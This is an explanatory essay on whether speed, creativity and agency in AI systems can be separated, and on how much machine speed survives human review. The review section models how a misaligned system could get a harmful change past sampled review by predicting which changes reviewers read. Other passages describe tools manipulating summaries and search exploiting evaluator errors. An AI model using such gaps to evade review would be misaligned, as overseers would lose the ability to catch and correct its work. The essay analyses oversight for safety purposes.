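# Whether speed, creativity and agency in AI systems can be separated, and which of them give a misaligned system an advantage

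## What speed, creativity and agency mean, and three senses in which they could be separate

People tend to lump speed, creativity and agency together when they call a machine "intelligent". Speed is how quickly a system thinks, creativity is producing new and worthwhile ideas, and agency is pursuing an outcome through action. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually picture a system with all three. Their chief worry is that it will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues outcomes its developers and users did not intend. People would then face an opponent that thinks faster than they do, has ideas they lack and keeps working towards its own ends.

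Some writers doubt that speed, creativity and agency have to occur together. A calculator is fast and has no goals. If creativity, too, can exist in a system without goals, then people can get both speed and creativity from tools that return an answer and stop, and can supply the goals themselves. A misaligned agent would then lose much of its advantage, because humans would have equally fast and inventive tools. But if the capacities cannot be separated, or can be separated only with sacrifices nobody will accept, then anyone who wants the speed and creativity will end up building an agent as well. Much therefore depends on what "separate" means, and the people who argue about it use the word in different senses.

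### The three capacities

Speed is how quickly a system completes a given piece of thinking. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers instantly, while a person with a pencil takes several minutes to get the same answer.

Creativity means producing ideas, designs or explanations that are both new and valuable. A cook who has run out of eggs is creative if she invents a sauce without them that guests ask for again. Shuffling a pack of cards well almost certainly puts it in an order that no pack has been in before, but this isn't creative because the new order has no value. The physicist David Deutsch uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to create new explanations.

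Agency means choosing a series of actions because of the outcome one expects from them, and adjusting them when they fail. For example, a traveller whose train does not come looks up the bus, finds it full and rings a friend who has a car. The timetable on her phone has no agency, because it gives her useful information but does not choose actions to get her to her destination.

### Why many copies are not a faster mind

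The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), between three forms that greater-than-human intelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms for an online reading group, compares them to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

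The first two of those improvements are easy to confuse, because a data centre that runs a thousand copies of a model gets a thousand times the output per hour. The reading guide gives three reasons why the copies still do not amount to one mind running a thousand times as fast. Someone has to be able to break the task into parts that can proceed in parallel. The parts have to communicate, which takes time. And no single copy thinks any faster than before. For example, a person looking for one fact on the internet at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. Large organisations have the same weakness. A chain store can spend months designing good procedures against theft, but when somebody pockets a packet of chewing gum, the store reacts only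 as fast as the employee standing there.

From this the guide infers that a sufficiently fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well. The obvious objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and habits. The guide answers that one fast system could take different approaches at different times. This is reasonable if the system can really change its approach. A group made up of a thousand copies of one model would not have much diversity either.

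Of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, quality superintelligence is the closest to creativity, but it is broader, since it covers any kind of better thinking. It also includes some speed. *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Each form is good at different tasks at first (its "direct reach"), but Bostrom thinks each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A gap between capacities at one moment may therefore not last. Still, producing a new form of intelligence is a long project, and a fast tool would not complete it unless a person or an agent set it to work and kept it working.

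Goals appear in none of the three definitions. For those one has to turn to an older argument.

### Tool and agent as two procedures

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research organisation that was trying to work out how to build a safe superintelligent agent. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had never explained why a very capable AI would have to be an agent in the first place. He described the alternative as a pair of short procedures. Both start with the same calculation. Let *D* be the data the system already has and *P* some quantity to maximise, such as the speed of a journey:

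1. Find the action *A* that would give the highest *P*, according to *D*.
2. *Tool:* show a person what *A* is, what would probably follow from it, and which other actions score well. *Agent:* carry out *A*.

His example was Google Maps, which scores a number of routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver into accepting the route.

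Karnofsky distinguished this from an "oracle". The institute's writings used that word for either an AI with its own goals that people keep in a box and question, or an AI whose goal is to answer helpfully. His tool has neither kind of goal. It also takes *D* as fixed. It can recommend collecting more data if that would improve the answer, but it does not collect the data itself, except perhaps through a few simple actions that its programmers have approved in advance.

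The argument depends on programmers being able to isolate step 1, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He believed that they could do so in nearly all the software of the day. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence by its nature involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. Google Maps meets the condition because engineers wrote its scoring step. It is much less clear that a large neural network does, because nobody writes a line of code that computes *P*, and the network may not have a separate step that computes it.

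Another objection is to step 2. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that the best plan for a large aim will look something like "fund that laboratory, send this email to this politician", or just a long string of commands to type, which a person can't judge. The person therefore depends on the tool's summary, and somebody has to tell the tool what makes a summary good. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree that the summary was accurate, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree scores very well. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem, and that the criterion for summaries has replaced the agent's goal.

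One of his readers objected that a tool reports which *actions* would yield a high *P* if somebody took them, rather than trying to produce the *output* that maximises *P*. Another answered that this distinction disappears as soon as *P* depends on how the operators react to what they read, since the system is then choosing its words for their effect. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread that reposted the argument for discussion, had noticed the same ambiguity in the first step. The system might be predicting what happens if humans carry out *A*, or what happens if this very computation prints *A*. A system that predicts the second is already weighing the consequences of its own behaviour.

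This seems the most useful point from the exchange because it clarifies the distinction between a tool and an agent. A program remains a tool in Karnofsky's sense as long as it scores plans without counting how its own report will affect the reader. It is a separate question whether engineers can hold a powerful system to that limit. Even if they can, a weaker form of Armstrong's worry about summaries remains, because a summary that isn't optimized to mislead may still omit the one drawback a person would have cared about.

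### Meadows's division and the eight combinations

Karnofsky's distinction has two sides, but in 2025 the essayist Richard Meadows, explaining why he had stopped expecting AI to destroy humanity, distinguished three "near-independent" attributes: intelligence, agency and creativity. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of problems, and agency as solving them in pursuit of one's own goals. An amoeba has agency with hardly any intelligence, and a pocket calculator is the reverse. For creativity he adopted Deutsch's definition and borrowed an example from the writer Sarah Constantin, in which someone mending an object tries the usual tricks without thinking and fails, then stops, looks again, and sees that one part has to go behind another. Meadows held that the AI of 2025 was highly intelligent but had neither agency nor creativity.

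His first term is intelligence, not speed, which makes the three harder to separate. He concedes in a footnote to his essay that they are not fully independent, because creativity is what lets humans solve a broader range of problems than other systems. His definitions make this overlap hard to avoid, because if intelligence is the range of problems a system can solve, anything that widens the range counts as intelligence. He adds that splitting intelligence into hardware, software and stored knowledge could give a cleaner division. Speed belongs mostly with hardware, and it overlaps less with creativity, since a system can run faster without having any new kind of thought.

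Meadows later accepted that speed is important. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, his reply to critics, he still denied that any knowledge is permanently beyond human reach. But he granted that a machine with the contents of every book could do an enormous amount of productive thinking before it needed to test anything against physical reality, and that thinking very fast would therefore give it a big advantage.

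In the same reply, Meadows says an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, a state that persists while it pursues its objectives, and some means of changing the world to suit its preferences. He admits that the theory behind this list, which ties agency to the way living things keep themselves intact, is more of a strong hunch than an established result. The standard is demanding. Suppose a language model, with software around it, books a flight, finds the seat taken and books another. It chooses actions for their expected outcome and adjusts them when they fail, so it has agency on the ordinary definition. It might still fail Meadows's test, because its weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its output) stay frozen throughout. Part of his conclusion about the AI of 2025 therefore comes from how he defines agency rather than from the systems themselves.

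This section uses speed in place of intelligence. A system can have or lack each of speed, creativity and agency, which gives eight combinations. "Fast" means much faster than a person at the same thinking task.

| Fast | Creative | Agent | Example, if creativity means new and valuable output | Example, if creativity means new explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | AlphaZero during a game of Go | None known |
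| Yes | Yes | No | A language model that returns a new, workable design and stops | None known |
| Yes | No | Yes | A high-frequency trading program | The same |
| Yes | No | No | A pocket calculator | The same |
| No | Yes | Yes | A person | The same |
| No | Yes | No | Natural selection | None known |
| No | No | Yes | A dog looking for a way out of a garden | The same |
| No | No | No | A rock | The same |

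Several entries are debatable. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, has agency only within the rules of the game. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any aim, over many millions of years. In the last column, "none known" for fast systems follows Meadows's 2025 judgement. His critics disputed it at the time, and some told him that language models were already creative by any reasonable standard.

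The most important row is for a system that is fast and creative but has no agency, since that is the tool people would want to own. At least one system fits this row under the looser definition of creativity, but under the stricter one, the only creative row with any examples is the one for slow, human-like agents.

### Three claims behind one word

An occupied row establishes only *logical separability*, which means that one capacity can exist without another. A single example is enough, however rare. *Statistical independence* holds across a population of systems if knowing that a system has one capacity doesn't change the probability that it has the other; in symbols, *P*(both) = *P*(first) × *P*(second). *Practical separability* depends on engineering and institutions. It holds if people can build one capacity without the other, at the level of ability they want, and can keep the two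 apart once the system is in use.

People easily confuse these senses, as one online exchange shows. Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, compared language models to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it and has no destination of its own. In the comments on his cross-post to the forum LessWrong, he wrote that intelligence and agency are independent, and that a tool can be much more intelligent than an agent. A commenter replied that the first claim was false if "independent" meant uncorrelated, but true if it meant only that something can have a lot of one and little of the other without contradiction.

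Another reader, who had taken the word in the logical sense, found the statistical sense more interesting. This reader said that social insects would dominate a count of all intelligent entities, and that the correlation would be negative because they have plenty of agency and little intelligence. The commenter replied that a count of everything should include rocks, which have neither, and that rocks make the correlation positive. The reader called that a statistical mistake, since one clump of points at zero and another higher up will always produce a positive correlation.

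A made-up list shows why neither could win. Sort things into those with both attributes, those with neither, and those with only one. The correlation is positive exactly when

(number with both) × (number with neither) > (number with intelligence only) × (number with agency only).

If the list contains 10 people, 10 chatbots and 1,000 ants, and we treat the chatbots as having only intelligence and the ants as having only agency, the left side (both traits × neither) is 10 × 0 and the right side (intelligence only × agency only) is 10 × 1,000, so the correlation is negative. Adding 2,000 rocks raises the left side to 20,000 and leaves the right side at 10,000, so the correlation becomes positive, although nothing about the people, chatbots or ants has changed. The sign of the correlation depends on what we include in the list, and no fact about minds determines what we should include.

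The two also meant different things by agency. The commenter meant the ability to make plans and act on them, while the reader meant anything that behaves like an error-correcting code, a definition that included two thermostats working against each other to control the temperature of a room.

The commenter remarked in passing that what mattered was plausibility and how hard a given kind of system is to construct, not head counts or insects. This is practical separability, and here the two sides did have something to disagree about. The commenter held that the main ways of producing either intelligence or agency tend to produce both, and that it is very easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. Barak did not deny that people could make agents out of language models, or that such agents would be useful, but he claimed that nearly all the computation, and so most of the intelligence, goes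 into the part without goals. The commenter replied that Barak was arguing this to people who already agreed, then added that the claim was probably either less interesting or less true than he supposed.

The hope that humans can have speed and creativity without creating an agent depends on practical separability. Logical separability is necessary for this but far from sufficient. Statistics could be evidence of practical separability if they came from a relevant population, such as the AI systems that companies build, but data on ants and rocks are irrelevant.

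Practical separability also draws the most determined opposition. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, can accept every row of the table and still reject the plan. He argues that an agent can always choose to do nothing except report an answer, so it matches a tool where action is useless and beats it where action helps, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. This argument about performance shows that a tool will never be better at a task than the best agent, but it leaves open how much worse the tool has to be. People may well accept a small shortfall for the sake of safety, but probably not a large one.

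## How much machine speed reaches a human who stays in charge

Fast tools only help people against a fast opponent if the speed gets through to the people. Deutsch believes that it will. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he takes up the fear that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, would outrun humanity because it could keep moving to better hardware. He calls this a fallacy, on the ground that the same hardware will speed up human thought. His reasoning has four steps:

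1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do the computations of any other computer, and the human brain is one of these universal computers.
3. A human brain can therefore think anything an AGI can think, unless it runs out of time or memory.
4. Technology can give people more of both, up to whatever level the AGI has.

He adds that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. He also argues in the same essay that a truly creative machine would have to be free to disobey, but these four steps don't depend on that claim.

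The first three steps concern what a brain could work out eventually. A clerk with a pencil could in principle calculate tomorrow's weather, but would finish long after tomorrow. Deutsch grants this in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he says that people could not solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. So if we are worried about speed, the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

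That step can mean two things. The technology might become part of the thinker, so that a person's own judgement runs faster, or it might stay outside, like a calculator, and pass its results to a person who reads them at the usual pace. Deutsch's claim would be true of the first kind, but nobody has it. With the second kind, which does exist, the person still checks results at human speed. A program may examine a thousand X-rays a minute, but a doctor who wants to check its findings has to look at the X-rays one at a time.

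### Patel's objections and the cost of catching up

A LessWrong thread, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, discusses the same gap using a remark of Einstein's that Deutsch likes to quote, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One commenter replied that the understanding must then belong to the man and the pencil together, and that Einstein himself understood the result only because the important points went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. The commenter accepted that if engineers slowly merged better hardware into his own brain, some future version of him might understand anything. But he said that version could not explain it all to his present self, any more than he could have explained semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. A person who has to approve an AI system's plan this afternoon is in the same position as the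 commenter's present self.

Patel objects to more than the fourth step. His essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022) rejects Deutsch's idea that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain, because the idea doesn't account for clever animals or for people who struggle with simple tasks. In the interview he first disputes that anyone can expand the speed and memory of a brain easily or without limit, then sets that point aside and presses three others:

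- According to a national survey of adult literacy, between 21 and 24 percent of Americans can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asks whether these people could really come up with the theory of quantum computing.
- Identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something in the hardware sets a person's ability.
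- A cat that works out how to jump on a door handle seems to form a theory and test it, so creativity may come in limited amounts, and humans may have a limited amount too.

Deutsch answers that a quarter of the population can't all have defective hardware, so they must lack software, meaning knowledge and culture. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. His relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. He suggests that parents may unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share and researchers have not measured. He attributes the cat's feat to a very sophisticated program in its genes.

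The reply about twins is weak because it relies on a trait that nobody has identified, but this argument hardly affects the question of speed. Even if Deutsch is right that anybody could learn anything, his own examples show that learning takes time and a strong reason to bother. An engineer who needs three years of study to judge a design can't keep up with a machine that produces a new one every hour, even if she could eventually understand each of them.

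### Amdahl's law and a ten-hour job

Computer designers have a formula for this kind of gap. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the share of the original time that a human needs, and *s* the factor by which machines speed up the rest. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the overall speed.

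If a person spends 10 hours on a job, 2 of them reviewing the result, *h* is 0.2. A tool that does the other 8 hours' work a hundred times faster needs 0.08 hours, or about five minutes. The review still takes 2 hours, so the whole job takes 2.08 hours, which is 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would make it only 5 times faster. An agent that also does the review a hundred times faster needs 0.1 hours in all, so it finishes about 20 jobs in the time a person using the tool finishes one.

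The person can save time by checking less. Reviewing only a tenth of the output takes 0.2 hours and brings the total to 0.28 hours, which removes most of the agent's lead. But a harmful change could then go unreviewed. Suppose the output consists of 100 separate changes and one of them is harmful.

| Who does what | Hours of other work | Hours of review | Total hours | Speed-up | Chance that a person looks at the harmful change |
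|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| A tool works, a person reviews everything | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 100% |
| A tool works, a person reviews a random tenth | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 36 | 10% |
| An agent works and reviews | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 100 | 0% |

A person can also look at a change and miss what is wrong with it, so the figures in the last column are the best case.

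Sampling catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If 10 of the 100 changes are careless mistakes, a random sample of 10 will probably include at least one, and the reviewer will learn that the tool is unreliable. But if a misaligned system is trying to get one particular change through, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer won't read it, and a higher chance if the system can predict which changes the reviewer will read.

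Other ways to shrink the human share have fewer drawbacks. Five reviewers working in parallel could finish in 0.4 hours, if the work divides evenly and someone pays for them. A tool that made review itself twice as fast would save an hour, whereas making the rest of the work a thousand times faster instead of a hundred would save about four minutes. So anyone who wants humans to stay in charge should work on making review faster. But most ways of doing that involve the machine directing the person's attention, which brings back Armstrong's worry about summaries.

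Gwern draws a harsher conclusion in a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. He allows that specialised tools may always beat a general agent at their own specialities, but argues that this does not protect the human who operates them. As the tools improve, the human's part takes up nearly all the time, so there is an economic reason to replace her with an agent that is even slightly better at operating them. This is right if operating the tools is all she does. If her job is also to make sure that the result is something people want, a faster operator is no replacement until somebody has a reason to trust it.

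### Chess when nobody is in a hurry

Chess players have already gone through this swap. In "advanced" or "freestyle" chess, people may use computers during the game. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were often not grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The main task left to humans was preparing the opening moves.

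The numbers from those years are less clear-cut. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan graded 850 performances by human-computer teams at eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and almost as many by programs playing alone. He graded them against Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's preferred moves most often, but their average error was slightly larger than the programs'. Matching a later engine's choices is only indirect evidence of good play. At most, people were still adding something in those years, though not on every measure.

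Correspondence chess is a better test of what humans add when speed is no obstacle, because players have days to think about a move and may use any engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes how he won the 32nd world championship. In 2017 he could still beat the Russian champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared. People and engines had missed it because, at a shallow look, it seems to lose a piece. By the time of the world final, engines based on neural networks had arrived. He took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a single pawn, then saw that the rest of his plan would take too long under the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried something else, and the game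 was drawn. He reports that strong events now regularly end without anyone winning a game.

Other players think humans still contribute. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong discussion, a former highly ranked player says he would compare several engines, since he knows their strengths and weaknesses, and that people still find opening-book mistakes that engines don't easily spot. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work between humans and engines. These are players' impressions, and they fit Edwards's account, in which the human share has become small but hasn't quite disappeared.

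So a slow human can become useless even with unlimited time, because the machine's judgement has become better than hers. But chess is unusually favourable to the machine, because the rules settle who has won and no player has to wonder whether the engine is secretly trying to lose. A person supervising an AI system has to consider both what counts as success and whether the system is pursuing it, and the record of advanced chess doesn't show how long humans will be needed for that.

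### When programmers write faster than their colleagues can read

Software companies now offer a more direct test, because they normally require one programmer to check another's work. A programmer submits changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. AI tools have made writing code much faster, but reviewing it still depends on how fast people read.

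*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one medium-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but that figure includes a general upward trend in the company. The researchers' more cautious estimate of the increase associated with AI use is 1.46 times.

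The number of pull requests in the whole company rose 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. This is how the checking changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

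The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many got no human review. The company had moved from the second row of the ten-hour example towards the third. Even so, human review remained a bottleneck. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

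He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality when checking became thinner. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that much of the earlier review caught little of importance. But the researchers point out that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They are even weaker evidence about misaligned systems, because nobody is likely to undo a change within two weeks if it was designed to go unnoticed. The data also come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

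AI developers' own public code provides similar evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI involvement. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI involvement, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat AI-written code. The rate was under 30 percent for people who run whole fleets of agents, but it was already only about 50 percent for the same group in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

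Some companies have stopped trying to have humans keep up with AI agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies insist that a person remain accountable at every step.

A much larger study measured how much of the speed survives to the end of the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased their output by very different amounts depending on where in the process one looks:

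| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that a large increase in one makes up for only a small shortage of the other. For example, if the two inputs start out equal and carry equal weight in the standard formula for such combinations, and human effort then stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the stage's output by only about 26 percent.

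They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data. The figures don't cover software that companies write for internal use, and they measure quality only indirectly. They also don't isolate the effect of supervision, because a release depends on many decisions besides code review. Still, a seventeenfold increase in code written led to a 30 percent increase in releases, which is far from Deutsch's equalisation, at least with the tools of 2022 to 2026.

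### Where speed does get through, and where nobody is fast

The human share can be far smaller than 20 percent, because in some kinds of work checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. If a computer finds two large prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. Suppose a 10-hour job needs 36 seconds of checking, so *h* is 0.001. A tool that is 100 times faster then makes the whole job 91 times faster, and the human in charge gets nearly all the benefit.

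Simulation can work in a similar way. An engineer might have a program test a million turbine blade shapes overnight, then spend the morning on the best one. She can ignore the rest as long as she knows the simulator is accurate. People established that accuracy at human speed, usually by testing real blades.

People can also review decisions in advance. A bank may set a rule that its computers freeze any card used in two distant countries within an hour. The staff may debate the rule for a month, but each freeze then takes milliseconds. Such a system is more than a tool because it acts without asking anyone, but it has hardly any agency because it doesn't look for another approach when the rule fails. Automatic defences like this can respond as quickly as a fast attacker if their designers foresaw the attack. If they didn't, people have to write a new rule while the damage continues. The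 rules may also be faulty. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its automatic trading program went wrong, and Gwern remarks that nobody was in the loop because a firm with humans in the loop could not have competed.

An agent, too, has to wait for some things. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. People in the room think and work 365 times as fast as everyone else, yet he finds surprisingly little use for it. They can't run a clinical trial, because the patients are outside. They can't even finish a review of published trials if they have to write to a scientist for missing figures. If Google sent its programmers in, they would come out a day later with a year's worth of improvements, but Google would still have to test them all in real conditions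 before customers could have them. The room is good for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before, such as simulating how a protein folds. For calculations that divide into independent parts, running 365 ordinary computers for a day is easier.

The same arithmetic applies to a supervised tool and an unsupervised agent in a laboratory. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 waiting for cells to grow, 30 on analysis and design, and 10 on human review. If the tool makes analysis and design a hundred times faster, the project takes 70.3 days. An agent that also does the review a hundred times faster needs 60.4 days. The agent was 20 times faster at the ten-hour job, but here it takes only 14 percent less time than the supervised tool. The saving is even smaller if humans do some of the review while the cells grow.

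Gwern warns against concluding that fast thinking is therefore harmless. An AI system, or a human brain copied into a computer, would not be shut in the room. It could send messages and order equipment, although a web page that loads in one second would seem to it to take six minutes. It could work on another task while it waited, and it would not age. He suspects that people who dismiss the advantage of speed are picturing the sealed room. His points are good reasons to expect an agent to use its waiting time well and to choose its experiments carefully, so that it needs fewer of them. With enough laboratories, it could also run a hundred experiments side by side, though each batch of cells would still take 60 days to grow.

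## How a system without goals can produce original ideas

Natural selection can produce new designs without any aim because offspring vary at random and some variants leave more descendants than others. The process works without intelligence as long as something separates the better variants from the worse ones and there is time for an enormous number of attempts. Computers can make these attempts much faster than living things can, and a language model's guesses are far better than random mutations. Together, these advantages can make the same process a practical way to find new designs and proofs.

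### How AlphaEvolve finds new programs

Computer scientists call this method generate-and-test. One part of a system proposes candidates, and another part, the verifier, decides whether they are any good. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the method to improve computer programs, including programs that construct mathematical objects. A language model proposes the candidates and the user typically supplies the verifier, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes a cycle like this:

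1. A person writes instructions for the task, a first program to start from, and an evaluator that gives any program a score.
2. The system picks some of its better programs so far, adds a prompt from a pool and passes them to the language model.
3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The system compiles the new version and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the new program is correct and ranks near the top, the system stores it as a possible starting point for later ones. Otherwise it drops the program.
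6. The cycle returns to step 2.

If the system stored only the highest scorers, it would soon have mostly near-copies, so the ranking also favours variety. One method is to run several populations that rarely mix. Another is to keep the best short program as well as the best long one, even if the short one scores lower.

The person makes the most important choice in this cycle by deciding what counts as a good score. The evaluator applies a formula, and the selection rule compares numbers. The language model comes closest to choosing something for the sake of an outcome, since it may work out which change would make a program faster before writing that change, but its role ends once it outputs the code.

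AlphaEvolve is better described as a search procedure than as an agent. Researchers often call it an agent, perhaps because the cycle as a whole moves towards higher scores and drops what fails. But its designers fixed the order of the steps, and if the programs stop improving, no step in the cycle looks for a different way to get what the user wants.

Supplying the goal can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Suppose an engineer uses a similar search to find the lightest bracket that can hold 50 kilograms. It may return one that holds the weight but snaps when bumped from the side, because she forgot to include sideways forces in the score. When she adds them and runs the search again, the new design may reveal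 another requirement she left out.

### What a thousand guesses are worth

If each candidate has a probability *p* of being good, and the candidates are independent, the chance that *N* of them include at least one good one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each generated idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good, then 1,000 ideas have a 63% chance of including at least one good one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. A person who had one idea a day would need almost three years to reach 1,000, while a computer might need an afternoon. Speed can therefore make up for a generator that rarely produces good ideas.

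But somebody still has to recognise the good candidate. Suppose one in 1,000 candidates is good on average, and the verifier passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones. Generating 1,000 candidates then gives the user about one true find and ten false ones. Generating 5,000 gives her about five true finds and fifty false ones, which is the same proportion.

| Share of bad candidates that the verifier passes | False finds for each true one | Chance that an apparent find is good |
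|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |

A better generator helps too. If one candidate in 100 were good, a verifier with a 1% error rate would let through only about one false find for each true one. Generating more candidates doesn't improve that ratio. The verifier therefore limits how many of the system's ideas a person can use.

Running the cycle for many rounds can raise the error rate. When a bad program gets a high score by mistake, it becomes the starting point for others, which tend to share whatever caused the mistake. After enough rounds, the stored programs may be better at exploiting the evaluator's mistakes than at the task.

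A misaligned agent has the same problem with its own ideas. If its human opponents have equally good generators and verifiers, imagination alone gives it no advantage. It would gain one if it could test ideas in ways that people can't or won't, such as by trying them on the public without permission.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Generate-and-test can obviously produce things that are new and valuable. It is less obvious how new they can be. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity:

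- *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first put wheels on a suitcase.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an established style or set of rules. A composer who writes a new fugue is exploring in this sense.
- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not think before. Non-Euclidean geometry did this by giving up an assumption about parallel lines that mathematicians had relied on for some two thousand years.

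In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi combine Boden's scheme with a distinction between two ways of judging creativity. *Functionalist* creativity depends only on whether the product is new, surprising and valuable. *Ontological* creativity also depends on the process that led to the product, and on the person and surroundings behind it. If a decorator accidentally mixes two tins of paint and gets a beautiful colour, the result may pass the functionalist test, although we wouldn't say that he had been creative. They conclude that agents built on language models already have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds, but not the transformational kind, and that they lack important parts of ontological creativity. Deutsch would go further and say that real creativity requires autonomy.

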